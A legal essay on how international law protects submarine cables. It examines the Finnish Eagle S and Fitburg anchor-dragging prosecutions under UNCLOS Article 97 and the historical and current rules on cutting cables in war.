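Not everyone accepts that the law is this deficient. *The Final Frontier of Cyberspace* (Guilfoyle, Paige and McLaughlin, 2022) examines how far lawyers could close the gaps by interpreting existing rules creatively, without a new treaty.

The boldest reinterpretation would treat cable sabotage as piracy. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try the crew in its own courts, whatever flag the ship flies. Article 101 defines piracy as an illegal act of violence that the crew or passengers of a private ship commit "for private ends". The target must be another ship or the people or property on it, or a ship, persons or property "in a place outside the jurisdiction of any State". Hartmann argues that a cable can be property in such a place, so no second ship is needed. Hartmann also argues that if nobody can attribute the sabotage to a state,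 other states may treat it as committed for private ends. On that reading, a government that hid its role would expose its crew to arrest by any navy.

Halog and colleagues reject the piracy reading. The International Law Commission explained in 1956 that the phrase about places outside any state's jurisdiction concerned acts on the shores of unoccupied territory. A saboteur who works for a government also has political ends. Hartmann replies that drafting history is only a secondary guide to a treaty's meaning. But the arbitrators who ruled in 2015 on Russia's seizure of the Greenpeace ship Arctic Sunrise called an attack on another ship an "essential requirement" of piracy. The piracy argument is also harder to make in an EEZ, where the coastal state has some jurisdiction over the seabed.

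Two objections would remain even if courts accepted Hartmann's reading. Article 106 makes a state that seizes a ship without adequate grounds liable to the flag state. Because most cable breaks are accidents, a navy could easily seize a crew that had only been careless. The reading also works only while the victim accepts the other government's denial, so a state that publicly accused a rival of ordering the damage would undermine its own legal ground for holding the ship.

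Some scholars look to the SUA Convention, a 1988 treaty on crimes that endanger ships at sea. Unlike the cable articles of UNCLOS, it requires a party that finds a suspect on its territory to either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. But its offences, such as hijacking a ship or planting a bomb on board, concern the safety of ships, and a crew that cuts a cable on the seabed normally endangers no ship. Hartmann adds that the convention does not authorise anyone to board a foreign vessel. A 2005 protocol created a boarding procedure, but that too depends on the flag state's consent.

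Cable owners can sue for damage without a new treaty, and Joel Coito, writing in CSIS's *Protecting Subsea Cables*, urges them to do so even when they do not expect the defendants to appear. The model is a case that Google filed in November 2025 against unnamed operators of a phishing service in China, mainly to deter them. A judgment could damage a shipowner's reputation and make insurance more expensive. To bring a foreign ship before an American court, Coito relies on a doctrine called constructive presence, arguing that a ship that breaks a cable in international waters is legally present in the coastal state if it harms the part of the cable inside that state's territorial sea. He does not claim that a court has accepted this argument for cables. Collecting the money could be even harder. The French fishermen who lost in Boulogne in 2009 were within easy reach of the court, but a company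 in a distant country whose only asset is one old ship may not pay. A civil judgment would probably have even less effect on a government that had ordered the damage.

Australia, New Zealand and Denmark have created protection zones in their exclusive economic zones, where they restrict or prohibit activities such as anchoring near cables. These protection zones are open to objection under Article 60, which permits safety zones around artificial islands, installations and structures. Hartmann cites the maritime lawyer Alexander Lott for the prevailing view that most international cables do not fall into any of these categories. Even a valid zone would not give the coastal state the right to stop a foreign ship suspected of sabotage. The zones may still prevent accidents, because most shipping companies have no reason to anchor where charts show that anchoring is prohibited.

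Hartmann doubts that a new treaty would attract the states that matter, and Coito expects China and Russia to stay out of one. A smaller agreement is easier to imagine. Article 110 allows boarding when a treaty authorizes it, so a group of flag states could consent in advance to inspections of one another's ships without amending UNCLOS. Halog and colleagues also suggest agreements that would settle which state has jurisdiction over each new cable. Such agreements would help with careless crews and with shipowners who cannot easily change flags, but a government planning sabotage would choose a ship from a state that had not signed.

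## Can a state prosecute a foreign ship that breaks its cables?

Finnish courts have disagreed on this question. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court held that Finland could not try three officers of a foreign tanker that had broken five cables outside the country's territorial sea. In August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal held that Finland could try them. The District Court followed that ruling in November, when it sentenced the captain and boatswain of another foreign ship to prison.

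The dispute is about Article 97 of UNCLOS, which reserves criminal proceedings over a collision "or any other incident of navigation" to the flag state and the accused person's own state. UNCLOS does not define "incident of navigation." The term clearly covers two ships colliding in fog but not a diver planting a bomb on a pipeline. A crew dragging an anchor across a cable falls somewhere in between, and what the crew knew matters a great deal.

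### Five cables on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2024 the Eagle S, an oil tanker flying the flag of the Cook Islands, was sailing from the Russian port of Ust-Luga towards the Mediterranean when its port anchor fell to the seabed. The ship carried on for about 90 km through the Gulf of Finland, dragging an anchor that weighed more than ten tonnes. The Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) reproduces the prosecution's timeline:

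| Finnish time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.26 pm | The anchor damages EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia |
| 3.20 pm | The Finnish authorities ask about the anchors, and two officers answer that both are up and secured |
| 6.04 pm | The anchor damages a cable belonging to Elisa, a Finnish telecoms company |
| 6.31 pm | It damages the CITIC telecoms cable |
| 6.40 pm | It damages another Elisa cable |
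| 6.44 pm | It damages C-Lion1, a telecoms cable between Finland and Germany |
| About 6.50 pm | The crew raise the anchor chain on the authorities' orders |

According to *Has the Eagle Landed?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the Finnish authorities urged the tanker's crew to enter the territorial sea, where Finnish forces boarded and took control. Finland therefore did not have to test whether it could board the ship in its EEZ. The defence later said that the authorities had forced the ship in. The District Court thought this made no difference, because anything the ship's officers had done took place before the ship entered the territorial sea.

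Prosecutors charged the master, the first officer and the second officer, alleging that they knew the anchor gear was in bad condition. The brake was worn out, the chain stopper was loose, and the rusty steel cable that should have held the anchor was attached to the wrong part of the ship. Prosecutors also alleged that the officers did not find out why the speed and engine revolutions had dropped sharply, and that they gave a false answer when the authorities asked about the anchors. They did not allege that the officers intended to cut cables or that anyone had ordered them to.

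The officers had an explanation for each point. They said that the chief engineer had put the loss of speed down to a mechanical fault, that the weather was bad, and that nobody on the bridge could see the anchor fall. They said the answer at 3.20 pm was an honest mistake, because nobody had lowered the anchor since the ship left port.

### Why the District Court dismissed the case

Finland relied on effects jurisdiction, a state's claim to try an act committed outside its territory because the harm occurred inside it. Under the Finnish Criminal Code, an offence takes place both where the offender acted and where the consequence named in the offence's definition occurred. The judges therefore asked, for each charge, what had happened in Finland.

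The main charge, aggravated criminal mischief, requires a particularly serious danger to energy supply or another vital function of society. A witness from Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, compared the loss of EstLink 2 to the loss of a nuclear power station. But the cable was carrying electricity out of Finland when it failed, and Finland's Energy Authority reported that the price of power there fell slightly as a result. The telecoms companies rerouted their traffic, and customers noticed very little. The court concluded that the danger was not serious enough for this charge. This is awkward for countries that have invested in spare capacity, because the better a network copes with a break, the harder it is to show that the break endangered anyone.

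The court accepted that two lesser offences, aggravated criminal damage and aggravated interference with communications, had taken place in Finland, because Finnish companies had suffered very large losses there. Finnish law therefore covered the officers' conduct, and the remaining question was whether UNCLOS prevented Finland from applying it.

The judges found that Article 97, which covers incidents of navigation, was an obstacle to prosecution. They did not think Article 92 was, because they read the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction over a ship as not covering the people on board. They relied on the International Law Commission, which drafted the earlier version of Article 97 and in 1956 gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation. They also relied on the Enrica Lexie arbitration of 2020, which arose after Italian marines on a tanker shot two Indian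 fishermen. The arbitrators held that an incident of navigation must relate to the "manoeuvring or movement" of a ship. The court found that the Eagle S case fitted this description because the anchor had fallen when its fastenings failed, and the officers' alleged neglect concerned their duties on a moving ship.

The prosecution argued that Article 97 does not cover intentional crimes. The court found nothing in the wording to support this, though it noted that some scholars would make an exception for a crew that drags an anchor on purpose to break a cable. The court also pointed to Finland's own cable protection statute, which applies outside territorial waters only to Finnish ships, citizens and companies.

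Many maritime lawyers were alarmed. Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law at Åbo Akademi University, said that if a flag state does not care, "no one can do anything about it" (Martin 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

### How the Court of Appeal got round Article 97

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision on 27 August 2026. According to the detailed summary in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the judges agreed that an offence is committed in Finland if its effects occur there. They added that this offence was also committed in the Cook Islands because it happened on a Cook Islands ship, so both states had jurisdiction. Article 92 did not change this, because it does not determine whose criminal law applies to an offence committed in two places.

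Article 97 was still an obstacle, so the judges considered why it exists. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the Lotus reached port. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey was entitled to do so. Shipping interests disliked the result, and governments later reversed it by treaty, so that only the flag state or the sailor's own country could prosecute a sailor over a collision. The Court of Appeal concluded from this history that an "incident" means something like a collision, an accident whose consequences nobody intended.

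The fall of the Eagle S's anchor and the damage connected with it could count as an accident of this kind. But the court held that the events stopped being an accident because of what the crew did when the authorities called. The officers gave a false answer, then kept going for more than three hours without slowing down or checking the anchors. The court said that at least the last four cables would have survived if the officers had stopped and checked. That was a realistic possibility because the next break came 2 hours and 44 minutes after the call.

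The judges were not persuaded by the 1956 example of cable damage, and they considered Article 113 irrelevant to which court could hear the case. Since the Cook Islands also had jurisdiction, the judges had to decide which country's jurisdiction should take priority. They applied Article 59, which requires states to settle conflicts over unallocated rights in the EEZ fairly and in light of all the circumstances. Most of the consequences had occurred in Finland, so they thought it reasonable to hold the trial there.

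The result seems sensible, but the line the court drew is hard to apply to EstLink 2, the most expensive cable. It broke at 12.26 pm, and nobody asked about the anchors until 3.20 pm. It is not obvious how a false answer then could change the nature of the earlier break. The Court of Appeal nevertheless sent the whole case back, including the claims for damages. Prosecutors can reply that the officers already had every reason to suspect the anchor when the ship lost speed. But then the case depends on what the officers should have noticed, and failing to notice looks much more like ordinary bad seamanship.

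EstLink 2 accounts for more than 99 per cent of the damages that the companies sought. Fingrid and its Estonian counterpart Elering, which own the cable, claimed about €105 million, made up of €55.3 million for repairs and €50 million for lost income. Elisa claimed about €287,000.

The two companies are unlikely to collect much of their claim, which is against three ship's officers. Fingrid (2025) also announced that the companies would not enforce the seizure of the Eagle S, because taking over and maintaining the tanker would probably cost more than it was worth.

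The officers went home to Georgia and India after the dismissal. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes a trial as unlikely because they would probably not agree to return. Whichever Finnish court was right, Georgia, India and the Cook Islands could have prosecuted under Article 97.

The reversal is not final either. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported on 29 October that an application for leave to appeal was going to the Supreme Court, which hears such cases only if it grants leave.

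### The Fitburg convictions

The appeal ruling mattered almost immediately because another cable trial was scheduled to open twelve days later, on 8 September (Helsinki District Court, *Käsittelytiedote* [notice of hearing], 2026). This time the defendants were still in Finland, under travel bans.

The Fitburg, a cargo ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, was sailing from St Petersburg to Israel on 31 December 2025. It dragged its anchor chain, with the anchor's shank (central shaft) attached, along the seabed for about 130 km. The chain crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two telecoms cables, one belonging to Elisa and the other to Arelion.

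On 5 November 2026 the District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three years and six months in prison. The Azerbaijani boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor on deck, received two years and ten months. According to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026), the court also ordered the two men to pay about €1.9 million in damages between them, and the captain to pay about €85,000 more.

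English-language news reports call the Finnish offence aggravated sabotage, while the court's translators in the Eagle S case called it aggravated criminal mischief. It requires intentional damage that seriously endangers vital services, but it does not require that a foreign government or anyone else outside the ship was involved.

The evidence of intent was much stronger than in the Eagle S case. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the anchor's locking mechanism worked. The anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg, and the drag mark on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russia's territorial waters, so the anchor must have gone down before the ship left those waters. The crew raised it only after the Finnish authorities had noticed it and told them, and the ship kept dragging it for about two hours after the authorities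 first made contact. The court found that the captain and the boatswain must both have known the anchor was down, that the captain had accepted this, and that the boatswain had actively helped to keep the ship going.

The court also treated undamaged cables differently in the two cases. In 2025 it dismissed as irrelevant the cables that the Eagle S would probably have hit if nobody had stopped it. In the Fitburg case it counted the seven cables and the pipeline that the chain crossed without breaking as attempted damage, and held that only chance had kept the harm small. The cases are not quite the same, since the Fitburg's chain did pass over those cables. Still, this approach removes some of the advantage a defendant gets from a network with good backups.

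The court held that it could try the offences because they were intentional and their consequences appeared in Finland. Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law at the University of Helsinki, told the Finnish news agency STT that the judgment builds on the Court of Appeal's interpretation and that the flag state also has jurisdiction. In Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026), Nuotio argues that the connection with Finland is so direct that Finland's claim can come first.

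An appeal could explore weak points in the judgment. The prosecution did not allege that the captain ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain helped lower it. According to *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (Perälä, 2026), the court found only that the anchor fell or that someone lowered it. Yet the court also concluded that the act was meant to do society as much damage as possible. Knowing that an anchor is dragging and not caring is serious, but it is not the same as wanting to harm Finland, and the published accounts of the judgment do not identify a motive.

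Nuotio also mentions the anchor's missing flukes, the broad blades that dig into the seabed. The judgment hardly discusses what happened to them. An anchor without flukes probably slows a ship less than a whole one, which might support the captain's claim that he did not know it was dragging.

The captain has appealed. Life.ru's *Осуждённые в Финляндии капитан и боцман судна Fitburg обжаловали приговоры* (2026), from a Russian news site with state funding, reported on 7 December that the boatswain and the shipping company were also appealing, and that the captain's lawyer expected the appeal to take up to a year. The Supreme Court could decide the Eagle S case before the Fitburg appeal is decided. If it restores the 2025 reading of Article 97, the convictions will be at risk of being overturned, though prosecutors could still try to rely on the exception some scholars make for deliberate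 dragging.

### Two cases that avoided the problem

A state can prosecute much more easily when the damage happens close to shore. In February 2025 Taiwan's coastguard detained the Hong Tai 58, a Togolese-flagged cargo ship with a Chinese crew, after a cable between Taiwan's main island and the Penghu islands broke. The break was inside the territorial sea, and in June a court in Tainan sentenced the captain to three years in prison for damaging the cable.

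The Taiwanese conviction took less than four months, whereas the Eagle S case had gone twenty months without a trial of the facts when the Court of Appeal ruled. The Taiwanese judges did not have to deal with Article 97, which applies only beyond the territorial sea. Taiwan is not a party to UNCLOS, but the same rules on the territorial sea apply as customary law. The law therefore protects a cable that breaks ten nautical miles from the coast far better than one that breaks thirteen miles out, beyond the territorial sea.

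The other case went to the flag state, as Article 97 provides. In October 2023 the Newnew Polar Bear, a container ship registered in Hong Kong, dragged its anchor through the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia and damaged telecoms cables nearby. The ship left the Baltic before Finland or Estonia could question the crew. China later accepted that the ship had caused the damage but said it was an accident during a storm. In May 2025, Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage.

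This prosecution is a counterexample to the complaint that flag states never act. But Hong Kong had a strong reason to act, because the case involved a major pipeline and two European governments kept asking about it. The Cook Islands and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have much less at stake when a ship that is registered there, but may never visit, breaks a cable on the other side of the world. Hong Kong had the captain, but the broken pipeline, the lost anchor and most of the investigators were in the Baltic, so it could hardly have built a case without help from Finland and Estonia.

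### The freedom of navigation objection

The Russian embassy in Helsinki says the Fitburg trial contradicts UNCLOS. Russia has an obvious interest in the case, but the legal argument is serious. Governments wrote Article 97 because they did not want sailors to face trial wherever the effects of an accident were felt. The effects of a cable break spread more widely than those of a collision, because each cable has at least two ends and often several owners. Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands could therefore have made claims much like Finland's over the Eagle S. If such claims were accepted, a crew passing through the Gulf of Finland would be subject to the criminal law of all these states.

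Governments could extend the same reasoning beyond cables. Most of what a ship does in an EEZ has some effect on the coast, so a government that wanted to harass foreign shipping could claim that a survey, a protest or a naval supply run had caused harm on its territory. Finland's courts would not endorse such a claim, but they cannot control how other governments use the argument.

The Court of Appeal did not change the rule for accidents. A captain whose anchor falls by accident, and who stops to check when the coastguard calls, can still rely on Article 97. This is a good rule in practice because it encourages captains to do what protects cables. The ruling also concerns only the power to try people, and gives no navy a new right to board ships outside the territorial sea. As Ringbom objected, the earlier judgment would have left ships free to keep breaking cables "without consequences".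 Protecting the freedom of the seas also means protecting other states' freedom to lay and use cables.

On balance, the reply is the better argument for a case like the Fitburg, if the court's findings survive the appeal. It is weaker for the Eagle S, where the exception depends on whether two officers lied or were mistaken about their anchor. It also gives prosecutors an incentive to present careless seamanship as deliberate, because on this reading they can bring a foreign crew to court for damage in the EEZ only if they allege more than an accident. The new Finnish approach does little about negligent damage, which is the most common kind and stays under the flag state's jurisdiction.

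### Proving sabotage

Governments around the Baltic initially feared that Russia was behind the breaks. Martin reported in August 2026 that officials from several North Sea and Baltic countries had become more confident that the incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them. Sweden had reached a similar conclusion about another ship, and the Eagle S defence submitted a news report of that decision as evidence.

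The Fitburg verdict came ten weeks after Martin's report and does not necessarily contradict the officials. They were talking about who was behind a series of incidents, whereas the court decided what two men on one ship knew. A crew can knowingly break a cable without any order from a government, perhaps to avoid a delay, to hide a fault from inspectors, or because it doesn't care.

The pattern of breaks is also poor evidence of a deliberate campaign, even though several ships from Russian ports dragged anchors across cables within a couple of years. Russia's "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned goods, consists of up to 1,000 ageing ships with obscure owners, and the Gulf of Finland is shallow and full of cables. Badly maintained ships are likely to lose anchors there even if nobody intends it.

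Tracking data and marks on the seabed can show which ship broke a cable, usually quite convincingly. Engine logs, radio recordings and the state of the anchor gear can show what the crew knew, as in the Fitburg case. Evidence of an order is harder to obtain because it is normally elsewhere, in a government office or on a phone that the police never find. In the Eagle S case, the police had the ship's voyage recorder, transcripts of its radio calls and WhatsApp messages, but the prosecutors still did not allege that anyone had given an order.

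The absence of state instructions from a ship's WhatsApp messages does not prove that no state gave any, since a competent intelligence service would not send them that way. But it does mean that even a successful prosecution is unlikely to establish that a state was responsible. A government with better evidence probably got it from intercepted communications or an informant, and may prefer losing the public argument to revealing its source.

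## What happens to the protection of cables in war?

Article XV frees belligerents (states at war) from the rules of the 1884 convention. At the signing, Lord Lyons, the British ambassador, put his government's broad reading of that article on record in the minutes, *Procès-Verbal de Signature*.

### Why the drafters left war out

The drafters had a wider proposal to draw on. In 1879 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of legal scholars, drew up *Protection internationale, en temps de paix et en temps de guerre*. Its rapporteur was Louis Renault, who later reported on the treaty negotiations. The text proposed making cable-breaking an international offence. In war, cables between two neutral states were to be inviolable, and belligerents who had to interrupt other cables were to do no more than necessary and repair the damage once the fighting ended. The 1884 convention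 adopted the peacetime offence but left out the wartime rules.

Governments said little in public about their reasons for Article XV. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister told the Commons in July 1882 that Britain wanted to settle the conference's scope before it met. The Belgian government's memorandum to its parliament, *Convention internationale pour la protection des câbles télégraphiques sous-marins*, mentioned Article XV in half a sentence and gave no reason for it.

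The likely reasons have to be inferred. The convention was a policing treaty, under which a ship's own state tried a careless or malicious crew. A state would not try its own naval officer for cutting a cable on its orders, so this system could not have restrained him. Britain could also expect to gain more than it lost from the right to cut cables, because its companies owned much of the world's cable network and its navy could reach everyone else's.

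### Manila, 1898

The United States and Spain, both parties to the convention, went to war in April 1898. On 26 April, according to Hansard, the First Lord of the Treasury told the Commons that Article XV left both free to act.

On 1 May an American squadron under Commodore George Dewey destroyed the Spanish warships in Manila Bay. The same day Dewey proposed that both sides use the cable from Manila to Hong Kong. The Spanish refused, and the next morning Dewey had the cable cut. Spain then ordered the cable's British owner, the Eastern Extension company, to seal the Hong Kong end, so the Americans could not use it either. On 23 May the Americans cut a second Eastern Extension cable, which ran from Manila to Capiz, also in the Philippines.

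The American forces seem to have cut cables only in enemy waters, although off Cuba this exposed them to heavy fire from Spanish forts. Before the expedition sailed, their chief signal officer had concluded that they could destroy even a neutral's cable, but only in enemy waters. Neither side cut a cable between two neutral countries. Spain talked of isolating the United States by cutting the transatlantic cables, but it would have had to cut them between British or French landing points. This would have antagonised Britain and disrupted Spain's own official telegrams to the West Indies, which crossed the Atlantic on British cables.

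### The British companies' claims

Eastern Extension asked the United States for £912 5s 6d, the cost of its repairs. Britain took up the claim, and an arbitral tribunal rejected it in *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Ltd. v. United States* (1923), published in the UN's *Reports of International Arbitral Awards*. Britain conceded that cutting the cables was a proper military measure and that no rule in 1898 required compensation. But it argued that fairness required payment, and that the United States had already paid a French company for similar damage.

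The tribunal noted that Article XV could be read as recognising an unlimited right to deal with cables in war, but it relied mainly on the broader principle that the object of war at sea is to deprive the enemy of communication across it. A belligerent may stop ships that carry the enemy's dispatches, so the judges saw no reason why it should not also stop telegrams.

Britain argued for compensation by citing cases where a belligerent may take neutral property only if it pays, such as the requisition of a neutral ship. The tribunal answered that payment is a condition of the right in those cases, but not of the right to cut a cable. It also refused to treat the company as neutral. Under its concessions, the company kept its stations in Spanish state offices, let Spain suspend messages and accepted the risks of operating there in return for a monopoly and tax exemptions. It had also obeyed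 the order to seal the cable in Hong Kong, which was British territory. The French company had repaired its cables at the Americans' request and given their navy a direct line to President McKinley, so the payment to it was a favour that created no right for anyone else.

The tribunal applied the same principles to a second British company's claim, the *Case of the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, Limited*, and found it even clearer that the company served as a Spanish public service.

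The Spanish terms were unusually strict, but a belligerent could use the same reasoning about neutrality against most modern operators, because any cable company needs a licence from the state where its cable lands and has to obey that state's orders there. A company with landing stations in both warring countries could look like a public service of each.

### Britain cuts Germany's cables

Britain declared war on Germany late in the evening of 4 August 1914. Within hours the British cable ship Alert was raising German cables from the bed of the English Channel and cutting them. The five it cut had connected Germany with France, Spain, Tenerife and, through the Azores, New York.

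Germany then had to rely mostly on radio, which anyone could pick up, and on cables that other countries controlled. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The telegram travelled partly over an American diplomatic line through Britain that Washington had let German diplomats use for peace talks. British codebreakers read the message, and its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war a month later. Cutting the cables had therefore both slowed German messages and pushed them onto routes where Britain could read them.

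Germany attacked cables too. In November 1914 a landing party from the cruiser Emden wrecked a cable station in the Cocos Islands that belonged to Eastern Extension, the company from the Manila case. The station had already sent a distress call, and an Australian cruiser responded and disabled the Emden.

After the First World War, the Allies kept the German cables they had seized. *Could the Undersea Data Cable System be 'Neutral'?* (McLaughlin, 2025) reports that the 1919 Treaty of Versailles made Germany's state-owned cables Allied property without compensation. It also cites the American view during the war that a neutral state had to prevent belligerents from using radio stations on its territory, but did not have to stop their cable traffic, because the other side could always cut the cable. Neutral states could thus avoid inspecting telegrams partly because cables had no protection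 in war.

Guilfoyle and colleagues conclude from First World War practice that states regarded any cable that landed in enemy territory as a lawful target, even without special necessity, but considered cables between neutrals off limits. Practice in the Second World War was much the same, and lawyers then lost interest in the subject as wireless replaced the telegraph.

### Which wartime rules exist

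The only treaty article that deals directly with cables in war is Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare. It covers cables that connect an occupied territory with a neutral one. The occupying army may seize or destroy them only in cases of "absolute necessity", and must restore them and pay compensation when peace comes. *Submarine Cables in the Law of Naval Warfare* (Kraska, 2020) objects that the exception practically cancels the rule and that the article does not address the open sea. Both points are fair, but an army that proved necessity would still have to restore the cable and pay compensation, which is more than the 1923 tribunal required of the United States.

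For everything else, lawyers have tried to work out the rules. The table compares three attempts. The first is the advice of the British government's law officers in 1900, printed in Villiers (1900), *Foreign Office to Law Officers*. The second is the Oxford Manual of 1913, in which the Institut de Droit International developed its earlier resolutions, *Câbles sous-marins en temps de guerre* (1902). The third is the current Newport Manual, published by the US Naval War College, as quoted in Guilfoyle's *Rethinking the legal protection of submarine cables in armed conflict* (2025). All three rule out cutting a cable in neutral waters.

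| The cable connects | British law officers, 1900 | Oxford Manual, 1913 | Newport Manual today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points in enemy territory | A belligerent may cut it | A belligerent may cut or seize it | Ordinary targeting rules apply |
| Enemy and neutral territory | A belligerent may cut it, including on the high seas | Only if absolutely necessary, and only near the enemy's coast or within an effective blockade; the belligerent must repair it and pay after the war | A belligerent may destroy it if "the necessities of war require" |
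| Two neutral territories | A belligerent should not ordinarily cut it | No right to cut it | Inviolable if no belligerent uses it, which nobody can establish |

None of these texts binds a state. The Oxford Manual was the strictest, and the navies of the First World War ignored its limits a year after it appeared. Guilfoyle points out that the Newport Manual's rule on cables between enemy and neutral territory relies only on a Naval War College study from 1902.

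The San Remo Manual of 1995, drafted by experts and officials from 24 countries, is also non-binding, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its casebook. Rule 37 gives belligerents a duty to "take care to avoid damage" to cables that do not exclusively serve them. That would cover practically every commercial cable today, but the duty is much weaker than a ban. Another rule allows attacks on enemy merchant ships that cut cables. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives cables no special immunity either. Both manuals apply the general test of whether an object is a military objective.

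### Can a shared cable be a target?

A telegraph cable in 1898 had a few known users, but a modern cable carries bank payments, video calls and military messages at the same time, and its owners cannot predict which route a particular packet will take. Lawyers draw opposite conclusions from this. The Newport Manual concludes that since nobody can tell whether a cable is serving the enemy, there are "no discernible rules" against attacking neutral commercial cables that the enemy uses. Guilfoyle answers that an attacker must show that the particular cable contributes to military action, and that cables, like roads and bridges, are not targets as a class. An attacker that cannot know what a cable carries may never be able to show that it contributes.

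The other dispute is about proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Guilfoyle and colleagues argued in 2020 that cutting a data cable would always fail this test, and so be "functionally unlawful", because the damage would spread through civilian life and into neutral countries.

The argument depends on what counts as harm. The 1977 treaty text lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and a bank that loses its connection has suffered none of these. Under the Newport Manual, economic losses from a destroyed cable therefore normally do not count. Floyd (2025), in *The Targetting of Undersea Communications Cables*, warns that existing rules may therefore justify attacks with devastating effects in developing countries. Guilfoyle looks for a solution in the French government's position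 that a cyberattack could amount to an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage. But that position concerns when a state may use force in self-defence, and it does not follow that commanders must count economic losses when choosing targets.

If service losses did count, the proportionality rule would protect some cables more than others. Cutting the only cable to a place like Tonga could cause enormous civilian harm, but cutting one of many cables across the Atlantic would cause very little, so the rule would hardly restrict it. A belligerent would have to cut several Atlantic cables to get a real military effect, and the civilian harm would be large enough for the rule to matter only if it did so.

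Ryan (2024), in *Submarine communication cables and belligerent rights in armed conflict*, agrees that no special wartime rules for cables have emerged, but argues that general rules may still forbid most attacks. Kraska doubts that governments would accept even the weak limits in the manuals. They differ partly because Ryan asks what the law permits, while Kraska asks what navies will do. The record since 1898 supports Kraska's expectation, but nearly all of it comes from a time when cutting a cable did far less harm to civilians.

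### UNCLOS and neutral states

UNCLOS has no equivalent of Article XV, so it does not state whether its cable articles continue to apply in war. Ryan argues that some of its protections still apply in war. *Damages to Submarine Cables and Pipelines in Time of Peace and War* (2024) applies UNCLOS in peacetime and the law of armed conflict in war. The International Law Association limited its 2026 conclusions to peacetime and left measures during armed conflict to the law of armed conflict.

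Whether the UNCLOS cable rules continue to apply in war makes little practical difference between enemies. Article 113 requires states to punish private crews, and no government will prosecute its own sailors for carrying out orders. The question matters more for neutrals. If Article 113 continues to apply, a neutral flag state must still punish one of its merchant ships that breaks a cable, even if a belligerent paid the crew to do it. A neutral state could also argue that its freedom to lay cables still limits what the warring states may do to them. That argument would be weaker between parties to the 1884 convention, because a belligerent could reply that UNCLOS preserved the whole convention, including Article XV.

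Kraska has proposed protecting cables through the law of neutrality. McLaughlin sees the appeal but doubts it would work. Unlike a ship, a cable has no nationality, so it is hard to call one neutral. A neutral state must also avoid helping one side, and nobody can separate the neutral traffic on a cable from the belligerents' traffic. McLaughlin also considers giving cables a special international status like that of UN vessels, or protecting them by analogy with installations such as dams, which have extra protection because an attack could release dangerous forces. The danger in attacking a cable is the loss of what it provides, and protection on that basis would be new in the law of war. The obstacles he lists include the cables' value as targets and governments' failure to solve the problem in the 140 years they have known about it.

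### Would a wartime ban have worked?

Even in peacetime, cable law works better against careless crews than against a state that wants a cable broken. It is weaker still in war, because damage to one side's cables helps the other, and the states with the strongest navies, whose restraint would matter most, had the most to gain from cutting.

A defender of Article XV would say that the drafters had no better option. Britain would probably not have signed a ban, and a convention without the leading naval and cable power would have been worth little even in peacetime. Even if Britain had signed, it would probably still have cut the German cables in 1914. The United States tried restraint on its own. Its Naval War Code of 1900, quoted in Hansard (1901), allowed its navy to treat cables within enemy territory as "the necessities of war may require", but limited the cutting of cables between enemy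 and neutral territory to the enemy's own waters. It withdrew the code in 1904, partly because other navies had not accepted similar limits. Leaving war out may also have helped the peacetime rules to survive, since governments could cut cables in war without breaking the convention. Britain had a ship ready to cut Germany's cables but waited until it had declared war.

This is a convincing argument against a complete ban, but a much weaker one against any wartime rule at all. In 1907 governments accepted Article 54, which required them to restore cables and pay for them. A similar duty at sea would have cost the United States £912 in the Eastern Extension case and would not have prevented Dewey from cutting any cables. Belligerents in 1898 and 1914 also mostly left cables between neutral countries alone, so a rule protecting those cables would have required little change. They held back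 partly out of self-interest, because they used neutral cables themselves and did not want to provoke the owners. That restraint might not have lasted if the cables had stopped being useful to one side.

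## How are cables protected in practice?

Cable companies assume that some of their cables will break every year regardless of the law, so they pay for spare routes and repair ships. Governments have added protection zones, patrols and, recently, many declarations.

### How often cables break

TeleGeography's *Is It Sabotage?* reports an average of 199 faults a year from 2010 to 2023, and ITU reports over 170 repairs in 2025. The yearly number has stayed fairly steady while the network has grown. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body that dates from 1958, keeps the leading database of faults. Its *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) reports that the network grew from 1 million km in 2014 to about 1.7 million km in 2025. At 175 faults a year, the fault rate fell from one per 5,700 km of cable to one per 9,700 km. The ICPC attributes this to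 better burial and routes that avoid risky areas.

Human accidents cause 70 to 80 per cent of cable faults, according to the ICPC. ITU attributes about 40 per cent to fishing and 25 per cent to anchors, but the anchor share is uncertain. The ICPC has also put it at about 30 per cent, or some 60 faults a year, while ITU gives 14 per cent for 2025 alone. Ship-tracking data has shown that anchors caused many faults that operators used to blame on fishing, so older statistics probably understate the anchor share.

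Natural hazards, abrasion and equipment failure cause most of the remaining faults. Natural hazards break fewer cables than people do, but a single event can break many at once. An earthquake off Taiwan in 2006 caused 13 faults within hours.

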